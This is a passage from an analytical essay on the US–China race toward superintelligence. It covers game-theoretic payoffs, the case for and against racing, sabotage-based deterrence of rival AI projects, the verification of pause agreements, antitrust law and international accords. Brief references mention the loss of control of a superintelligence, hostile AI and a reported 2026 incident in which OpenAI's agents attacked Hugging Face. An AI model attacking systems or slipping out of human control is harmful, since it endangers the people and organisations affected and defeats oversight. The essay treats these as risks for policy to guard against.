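In the first column, racing is always better for each country, so both race and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. In the second, a country should do the same as its rival. In the third, it should hold back regardless of what its rival does, because the danger added by a second reckless project would outweigh the benefit of racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, similarly finds that a mutual pause can be the only stable outcome if even the loser's misaligned AI could cause a disaster.

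No one knows the real payoffs, so governments' beliefs about them matter most. If American leaders put *c* at 10 and Chinese leaders put it at 40, the Americans will race whatever China does, and China's best reply is to race too. A government that thinks the danger is small can therefore draw another into the race, even if the other thinks the danger is large.

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish cheating later. This works less well for AGI, since the game ends when someone builds it. In a repeated version of the model, there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI in a given round. If countries choose a strategy once and stick to it, restraint is stable when

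C − F > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*],

where C is what a country earns in a round when both hold back and F is what it would earn by racing alone. With the numbers from the first column, the part in square brackets is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, C must exceed F by about 1.6. If the chance is 50%, C must exceed F by 14. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, so governments that want an agreement should seek one early.

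### The commitment problem

A race can also lead to war. A state that expects to become much weaker than its rival may prefer to fight now, even if both would be better off with a peaceful deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising state can't bind itself to keep the deal after it becomes stronger.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. Today the declining state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to it. In five years its chance will be 10%, and war will be worth 10 − 15 = −5. The rising state could promise to leave it 40 permanently. Both would prefer that to a war now, which is worth 35 to each. But in five years the rising state could break its promise and take everything, because its rival would no longer gain by fighting. A compounding lead in AI would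 make this problem worse, because power would shift further in less time.

Nuclear weapons greatly reduce the problem. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND volume, compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. China would therefore not need to start a war now to avoid being conquered later, provided its nuclear forces could still survive an attack. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take less important territory, so a war over such territory is more plausible than a war for national survival.

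However, a government that wrongly expected its nuclear weapons to become useless might attack. Brundage adds that the Cold War's relative stability took years of diplomacy and military planning to achieve, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

### The case for racing

Those who want the United States to race argue as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.
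2. An authoritarian government would use that advantage to dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent.
3. China will try to build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
4. The United States and its allies should therefore build it first.

Aschenbrenner makes this case in *Situational Awareness*, and Amodei argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The argument doesn't require the American government to be especially virtuous, because elections and independent courts still limit what American leaders can do, and a Chinese leader with superintelligence would face fewer limits.

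The third premise is the most doubtful, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing but give an example in which racing looks rational. In the example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. But the 20% isn't fixed, and an agreement that reduced it to 5% would make restraint the safer choice.

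### *The Manhattan Trap*

In their main reply, Katzke and Futerman assume, as the racers do, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They use these assumptions to argue against racing, since a country would have to survive three dangers to win.

The first danger is war, because China would have good reason to attack a project that threatened its nuclear deterrent. Spying makes little difference to the overall danger, because the United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal the results, and China has a stronger reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman cite wargames by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries that were behind regularly turned to military force.

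The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be hard to conceal. The danger might also be avoided if China expected to win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The second danger is loss of control, which would be worst with a system that could defeat every other army. Slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so only very fast progress is likely to bring a decisive advantage, but it also leaves researchers the least time to develop safeguards.

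The last danger is that whoever controls the system could seize power at home. A hurried, secret project would leave the public little say in preventing this, so a country could lose its democracy even if protecting democracy was its reason for racing.

Winning a race also doesn't end the danger. The United States built the atomic bomb first, but it still came close to nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war was between one in three and even.

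Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. In their example, both countries get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that gives its rival a probability *q* of cooperating should then cooperate if

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

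which is true whenever *q* is above one ninth. Even a country that strongly distrusted its rival should hold back. But this depends on generous numbers. With the payoffs in the *c* = 40 column above, a country would need to be more than 60% confident.

The argument works well against anyone who is sure that superintelligence will be decisive. It is less effective against someone who wants a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman accept the United States can pursue without racing to superintelligence. It would also fail if a government wanted dominance more than security. Such a government might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma again.

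Trust may also be harder to establish than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian technology. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out. But in the RAND volume, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected. The leading developers currently build their most powerful models for paying customers, so a superintelligence project might look much like ordinary business until late in its development.

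### Are the United States and China in this race?

American behaviour fits the definition of a race fairly well. President Trump has said that "America is going to win" the AI race, and Hegseth's January memorandum puts speed ahead of alignment. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states. In 2024 the top recommendation of a congressional commission on China was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, though the government has not started one.

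The evidence about China is more mixed. Abraham and colleagues note signs that the United States focuses more on building frontier models, while China may care more about spreading them through its economy. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Chinese factories also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A country with these priorities could gain a lot from AI without being the first to build the most capable model.

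In Abraham and colleagues' model, this reduces the difference between A and B. If China's leaders thought that coming second was worth 80 instead of 20, racing alone would gain them only 6 points instead of 24. They would then prefer mutual restraint even if they rated the harm from a catastrophe as low as 10. If the United States raced anyway, China would lose only 6 points by holding back.

But China's priorities may partly reflect its shortage of chips, and it might aim for superintelligence if it had more. Chinese companies already compete near the frontier, whatever their government's plans emphasise, and outsiders might not notice a secret project. The public evidence suggests that American developers are racing one another and that the United States and China are in a broader contest over technology, though so far only the American side openly treats superintelligence as the goal.

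### Did AI companies promote the race story?

*Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the leading American developers promoted the idea that the United States must win at all costs, and that the Trump administration then adopted it. The timing is consistent with this claim. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published his case for racing in June 2024. Altman warned in the Washington Post in July that authoritarian states might control AI, and Amodei's essay followed in October. The congressional commission made its recommendation in November, and in July 2025 the White House called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Companies also benefit from the idea, because it helps them argue for faster permits, public money and lighter rules.

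But the rivalry is older than these essays. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials already wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the call for a race to superintelligence had not yet affected American policy much. The companies and their former staff probably did less to start the rivalry than to turn it into a race for superintelligence. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims about China carefully, though it doesn't make those claims false.

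The companies' leaders supported Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, which suggests that the companies' position has also shifted. But the White House resisted the call. Officials now have their own reasons to believe in the race, so the companies could not end it just by changing their minds.

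## Sabotage as deterrence

A state that can't persuade its rival to slow down might damage the rival's computers instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of such attacks could keep the great powers from racing for AI dominance. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

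The attacks form an escalation ladder that starts with small, secret ones, such as interference with a training run. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that starting with small attacks gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out how much force is needed.

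The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which means not falling behind other countries. These three parts conflict in some ways. Nonproliferation requires security good enough to stop criminals from stealing a model, but MAIM works best if foreign governments can still break in. Competitiveness requires better models, but MIRI points out that a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, the ability that worries rivals most.

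### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance even if nobody has agreed to a system of deterrence, because they have both the motive and the means. To make the threat more stable, they recommend that governments tell one another which projects they would attack, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack need not kill many people. They also advise governments against protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance.

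An American official who expected Chinese sabotage might still reject the recommendation, preferring to fortify American data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), splits the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
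2. China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

These multiply to about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can find each step plausible and still expect the prediction to fail.

Whether the recommendation is wise also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much a slowdown would help researchers make superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks researchers will almost certainly fail without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

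### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM each side threatens to attack first. RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal eight days after it appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later added that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain by striking first.

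Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think it is wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, because it is closer to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme and only has to last until states can agree on something better. But Iran is a weak precedent for attacking China or the United States, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

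MAIM relies on five conditions. The table compares them with nuclear deterrence, partly following Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*:

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| States see the danger in time | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | A better algorithm is invisible from outside |
| The response works | A few surviving warheads can destroy cities | The owner can repair or move a data centre |
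| The threat is credible | A state under nuclear attack has little left to lose | A state must attack first, because of a forecast |
| Retaliation stays limited | Fear of unlimited retaliation is what deters | A limited attack must not lead to a nuclear war |
| The red line is clear | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI research becomes automated little by little |

### Seeing a project in time

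Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but those counts can mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made up for a shortage of hardware. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Watching more closely can add to the tension, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too.

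Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that their plan would at least add inspections and regular talks. MIRI finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a government can't tell whether its rival has crossed a red line without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary spying and add inspections later.

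That would work only if the spies could detect models that developers use internally before announcing them. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger exists without MAIM. But a government that has promised to attack dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on doubtful intelligence than one that hasn't.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think large AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most developers is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

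MIRI replies that sabotage would probably cause only delays. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both countries but didn't stop them.

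Dispersed computing would make sabotage harder still. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers may learn to train a model across many sites. If a project used 20 sites and needed only 10, an attacker would have to disable at least 11 at about the same time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spreading out and fortifying a project takes time and money that could have gone into research.

Delays may be enough for China, however, because sabotage that set the United States back six months could remove most or all of its lead. One reader who defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney counted the theft of a model as sabotage too, since it also narrows the gap. But Russia has almost no AI industry and would gain little from a six-month delay. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country in Russia's position might prefer a preventive war.

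### Credibility and retaliation

Rehman and colleagues doubted that either country could carry out the larger threats. Mazarr recalls them arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

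Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that stopping it is self-defence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, just as attacking a data centre seems extreme today. They also think intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare for sabotage, and that a state can prove its resolve with small attacks before it threatens larger ones.

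The lower steps of the ladder are believable because states already hack each other regularly. The higher steps are harder to believe because the target can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat as evidence that deterrence works, since no rival has dared to take down the American power grid. But if the threat of retaliation protects the grid, it might protect American data centres too. Rivals would therefore be most afraid to make the attacks most likely to stop a project.

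Retaliation might also be hard to limit. A data centre that trains AI models may serve banks or the armed forces as well, so a strike on it could look like the start of a wider war. Moving AI projects to remote sites would reduce this risk. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that secret sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible, but the victim might blame the wrong country, especially if China and Russia both had a motive.

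### Where the red line is

Hendrycks and colleagues focus on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves rather than helping human researchers, as they do today. Critics object that a developer could get there in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, no government would start a war because the share of Anthropic's AI development tasks led by Claude had risen from 26% to 27%.

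A red line at full automation might also come too late. MIRI warns that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Laws often require "reasonable" behaviour without defining it, and governments can use regular talks to explain what worries them.

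Vague red lines work best when everyone can see that someone has crossed them. A power cut across the United States would be obvious, but a company's progress from 60% to 90% automated research might not be. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily, but both countries would have to give up some of AI's benefits.

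### Why the leader might race anyway

Even a rival with good intelligence and a clear red line might fail to deter the leader. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. If so, the leader might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Mutual restraint would then not be an equilibrium, because a country could gain by abandoning it alone.

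Some invented numbers show what it would take to make restraint stable. Suppose that holding back is worth 50 to the leader and a successful bid for dominance is worth 100. If sabotage stops the bid, the leader gets 50 − *k*, where *k* is any harm beyond losing the project. If sabotage works with probability *s*, the leader does better by holding back when

*s* × *k* > (1 − *s*) × 50.

| What a sabotaged leader loses | *k* | How reliable sabotage must be |
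|---|---|---|
| Only the project | 0 | Even 99% is not enough |
| Also its most expensive data centres | 20 | Above 71% |
| Also a war over other targets | 200 | Above 20% |

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the action's benefits. Sabotage is probably too unreliable to deter by denial alone, so MAIM would need to threaten punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

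Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a leader determined to race. The leader would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer research methods if its rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would persist against such a strong response. Slowing a reckless project would help, but it would provide much less stability than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

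### When a rival would strike

A rival's decision to attack depends heavily on whether it believes the leader is about to gain lasting dominance. Suppose the rival values the present balance of power at 100, permanent domination by the leader at 0, and a major war at −100. It has three options, again with invented numbers:

| Option | Chance of stopping a bid that would otherwise succeed | Chance of starting a major war |
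|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 0% |
| Cyberattack | 30% | 2% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 25% |

If *p* is the probability that the leader will gain lasting dominance when nobody interferes, the options are worth

wait = 100 × (1 − *p*)

cyberattack = 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 100 × (1 − 0.7*p*)

missile strike = 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × 100 × (1 − 0.2*p*).

| Rival's belief *p* | Wait | Cyberattack | Missile strike | Best choice |
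|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0 | 89.1 | 48.5 | Wait |
| 50% | 50.0 | 61.7 | 42.5 | Cyberattack |
| 90% | 10.0 | 34.3 | 36.5 | Missile strike |

The rival should wait if *p* is below about 13%, use a cyberattack if it is between 13% and 86%, and fire missiles if it is above 86%. A single intelligence report that raised *p* from 80% to 90% could therefore move the rival from a cyberattack to open war, even if the report was wrong.

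Whether a rival would attempt sabotage also depends on how it expects the target to react. If a missile strike had a 50% chance of starting a major war, the rival would not choose it, even if it were certain that it would otherwise be dominated.

The leader could try to reassure its rival by promising not to misuse its power, but this runs into the commitment problem. Delaney suggests building the promise into the technology: American developers could train their models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. China would need a way to verify this, and American leaders might not want to accept the constraint.

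### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes an alternative based on a different view of first-mover advantage. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would get one big chance to dominate the others. He also expects discoveries to take years to turn into products and weapons. He notes that Chinese experts mostly seem to already see the contest this way.

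Under his Resilient Equilibrium strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would watch other countries' progress closely and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would disperse and defend its data centres, strengthen its essential services, and prepare the public to cope with disruption.

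Events in 2026 support part of this view. Early in the year Mazarr expected a series of serious but limited AI incidents, possibly beginning within months, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Progress has also been uneven. Kimi K3, for example, was strong in web design but weak in hacking. But Amodei claims that AI research sped up drastically in the summer, which is a reason to doubt that progress will stay gradual. The promises would matter most if one company pulled far ahead within months, and that is also when its rivals would be most tempted to break them.

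### The AGI Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal that depends less on how fast AI develops. They think an all-out race is dangerous because states expect whoever builds AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to be able to "ride out" the transition without trying to win the race or slow it down. It would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

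The strategy allows for a large first-mover advantage, but it assumes that a country can prepare well enough to survive a rival's lead. That assumption would be false if superintelligence quickly gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might, which is their main reason for wanting to stop a bid before it succeeds.

Incomplete resilience could also make a rival more willing to fire missiles. In the example above, suppose better computer security cut a cyberattack's chance of success from 30% to 5%. The rival would not attack at all until *p* reached 58%, up from 13%, which makes an attack less likely. But it would fire missiles once *p* passed 59%, down from 86%, because hacking would no longer be a useful alternative. If the leader also halved a missile strike's chance of success to 40%, for example by dispersing its data centres, the rival would not fire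 missiles until *p* reached about 96%.

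## Agreements and strategies that keep options open

Sabotage and better defences both assume that rivals will keep building. Governments could instead agree to limit what anyone builds. A bare promise to "slow down" would mean little, because each side could interpret it as it liked. A workable agreement has to specify four things:

- **The activity.** The agreement might limit training new models, using existing models for AI research, or releasing models to the public.
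- **The threshold.** It might allow training runs below a certain size, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- **The duration.** It might last a fixed number of months, or until models pass agreed tests.
- **The penalty.** A country that cheated might lose its supply of chips or face sanctions, or the other side might simply resume work.

The most important choice in an agreement is which activity to restrict. If it bans only releases, a developer could still use its best model for its own research. A ban on large training runs would still let developers use existing models to look for better algorithms. Better algorithms also make any computing threshold out of date. If they halve the computing needed each year, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a quarter of that in two years, so the threshold would have to fall too.

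The threat to resume work is a believable penalty for breaking an agreement, because the other side wants to resume anyway, but it is useless against a cheat who has already built a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a harsher threat, "mutually assured compute destruction". In its scenario, humanity also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. In announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in their story, but would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The plan would remove the leader's advantage, and with it much of the fear that drives a race. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who know they are level take the greatest risks, so the plan would be dangerous if the limits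 failed.

### What inspectors could check

Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days and 1,000 chips about eight years. A small hidden stock would therefore not matter much, but a small percentage error in a large count would. If the world made 10 million chips and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing chips could complete one of these runs every month.

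Large data centres are also hard to hide. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. But satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need to visit and examine the records of randomly chosen machines. If 5% of the machines were doing forbidden work, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with 60 random checks. If only 0.5% were, they would need about 600 checks for the same chance.

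| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many advanced chips a country has | Smuggled chips and old stock |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the large data centres are | What the computers are doing |
| Inspections | Forbidden training on declared machines | Undeclared sites and better algorithms |

Developers would worry that foreign inspectors might steal their models. Engineers might solve this with sealed devices that record how much training a chip has done without revealing the model, but both governments would have to trust that nobody could fake the readings. Limits on using a model for AI research would be even harder to verify, because that work can look much like ordinary programming for a customer.

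### A six-month lead and a three-month pause

How much verification a leader needs depends on its lead. Suppose the leader considers pausing for three months:

| Lead before the pause | Lead afterwards if the follower also pauses | Lead afterwards if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month behind |

Suppose the leader values coming first at 100, coming second at 40 and a catastrophe at 0, and that the pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Carrying on is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. With a six-month lead, the leader comes first even if the follower cheats, so pausing is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85 and requires no trust. With a two-month lead, pausing is still worth 85 if the follower also pauses, but only 0.85 × 40 = 34 if it doesn't. The leader should then pause only if it is more than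 about 90% sure that the follower will too.

This calculation treats a short lead as being as good as a long one. If the leader valued coming first by only three months at 85, an unmatched pause would be worth about 72, and even a leader six months ahead would have to be 61% sure. It also leaves out the risk from a follower that neglects safety while the leader waits. The leader can't repeat the offer, because a second unmatched pause would use up the rest of its lead.

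China might advance less than three months during a three-month American pause. If half of its progress depended on American models and chips, it would advance by a month and a half, leaving the leader four and a half months ahead. But China would have less reason to sign an agreement for a matched pause, since that would keep it six months behind. It might ask for chips or a share of the benefits in return, and it would want proof that American developers weren't still using hidden models for research.

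The American lead over China is about four to nine months, so the country as a whole could probably pause once for three months and stay ahead. A single company has to keep any pause much shorter, because its American rivals are often closer behind. Anthropic's six-week delay was short enough for the company to withstand without a matching promise from anyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

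### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is an obstacle for American companies that want to pause together. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers would pay more or get worse products. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would endanger the public.

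Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let AI companies discuss safety. The Associated Press reported that Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. It also reported that on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

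Companies' public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, since courts generally require more than similar behaviour that each company could have chosen on its own. But the lawsuit may still discourage talks, because a company's lawyers would probably prefer to cancel a meeting about pausing than risk having to defend it at trial.

An antitrust waiver for sharing test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour would carry little risk for customers. One that let companies agree on when to train or release models would do more for safety but could protect them from new competitors. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American developers. Government officials could reduce that danger by attending the talks, publishing what the companies agree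 and setting an end date. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share safety information, but perhaps not to let them agree on a joint pause.

A waiver would also leave unwilling companies free to continue. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the leaders of Nvidia and Meta oppose a slowdown, and that executives who met Trump in September signed an agreement that relied mostly on companies policing themselves. Only a law could bind every American developer, and the bills before Congress would not bind Chinese developers.

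### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

The most detailed international text of 2026 is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November (text in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of test results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This promise is valuable because it covers systems outsiders can't see.

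The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adding the developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

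The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. It names activities, such as testing and reporting, but sets no capability threshold, deadline or penalty. Developers need to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise whistleblowers safe ways to raise concerns, but OpenAI and Anthropic have most of their staff in the United States, whose government made no such promise. The Paris Call could still help a later agreement, because inspectors will need common tests before they can enforce a common limit.

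Other efforts were broader and vaguer. On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

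A year is little time to negotiate a treaty, but the American lead in AI could come and go in that time. The framework also depends on the United States and China, which can each veto a binding Security Council resolution. A narrower promise may be easier to get. Guterres told the Council on 24 November that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents had already endorsed that principle in 2024. Endorsing it did not weaken either country's position in AI, which is probably why they could agree on it.

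### RAND's seven strategies

A government can't know in advance whether such agreements will succeed. In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which compares seven strategies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises them in three families. "Coexistence" here means that people live alongside advanced AI, so it includes a strategy of dominating other countries:

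| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals |
| | Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, sharing control and computing power |
| | Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases and testing, and be ready to recover from incidents |
| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
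| | Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop foreign projects, by destroying them if necessary |
| | Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could survive hostile AI |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Let markets and rapid improvement produce safety along the way |

The Deterrence strategy differs from MAIM in that the United States would first give up its own frontier AI development. Continuity of Society is a last resort for when every attempt at prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible.

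The best choice depends on five uncertainties:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy advanced AI | Restrain it, suppress it or protect some people from it |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
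| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Acting alone may make sense, if the United States can stay dominant | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can technology controls suppress AI projects? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead while cautious countries wait |

Most strategies work only if several conditions hold at once. A Moratorium makes sense if danger is close and countries can cooperate. If danger is close but they can't cooperate, the United States is left with Deterrence or preparing for the worst. Dominance requires a decisive advantage and an AI its owner can control, and a lead of months over a nuclear-armed rival is a poor basis for it. Deterrence also looks doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a major power's AI projects.

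### The case for Freedom of Action

Given these uncertainties, RAND recommends a strategy it calls Freedom of Action, under which the United States would invest now to keep several courses of action open. First, the government would invest in AI safety and prepare society for disruption. Second, it would develop ways to monitor frontier AI and verify agreements. Third, it would adapt its national security institutions to AI. Fourth, it would help citizens, companies and officials respond to a crisis, including by writing emergency plans.

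Keeping options open is worth paying for only if a warning comes before the options disappear. Suppose there is an even chance that danger is close. Acceleration is worth 100 if danger is distant and 0 if it is close. A Moratorium is worth 40 if danger is distant and 80 if it is close. Committing now is therefore worth 50 for Acceleration and 60 for a Moratorium. A flexible government pays 5 for its preparations, continues developing AI, and switches to a Moratorium if it gets a warning in time. If *w* is the probability of a timely warning when danger is close, flexibility is worth

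0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80*w* − 5 = 45 + 40*w*.

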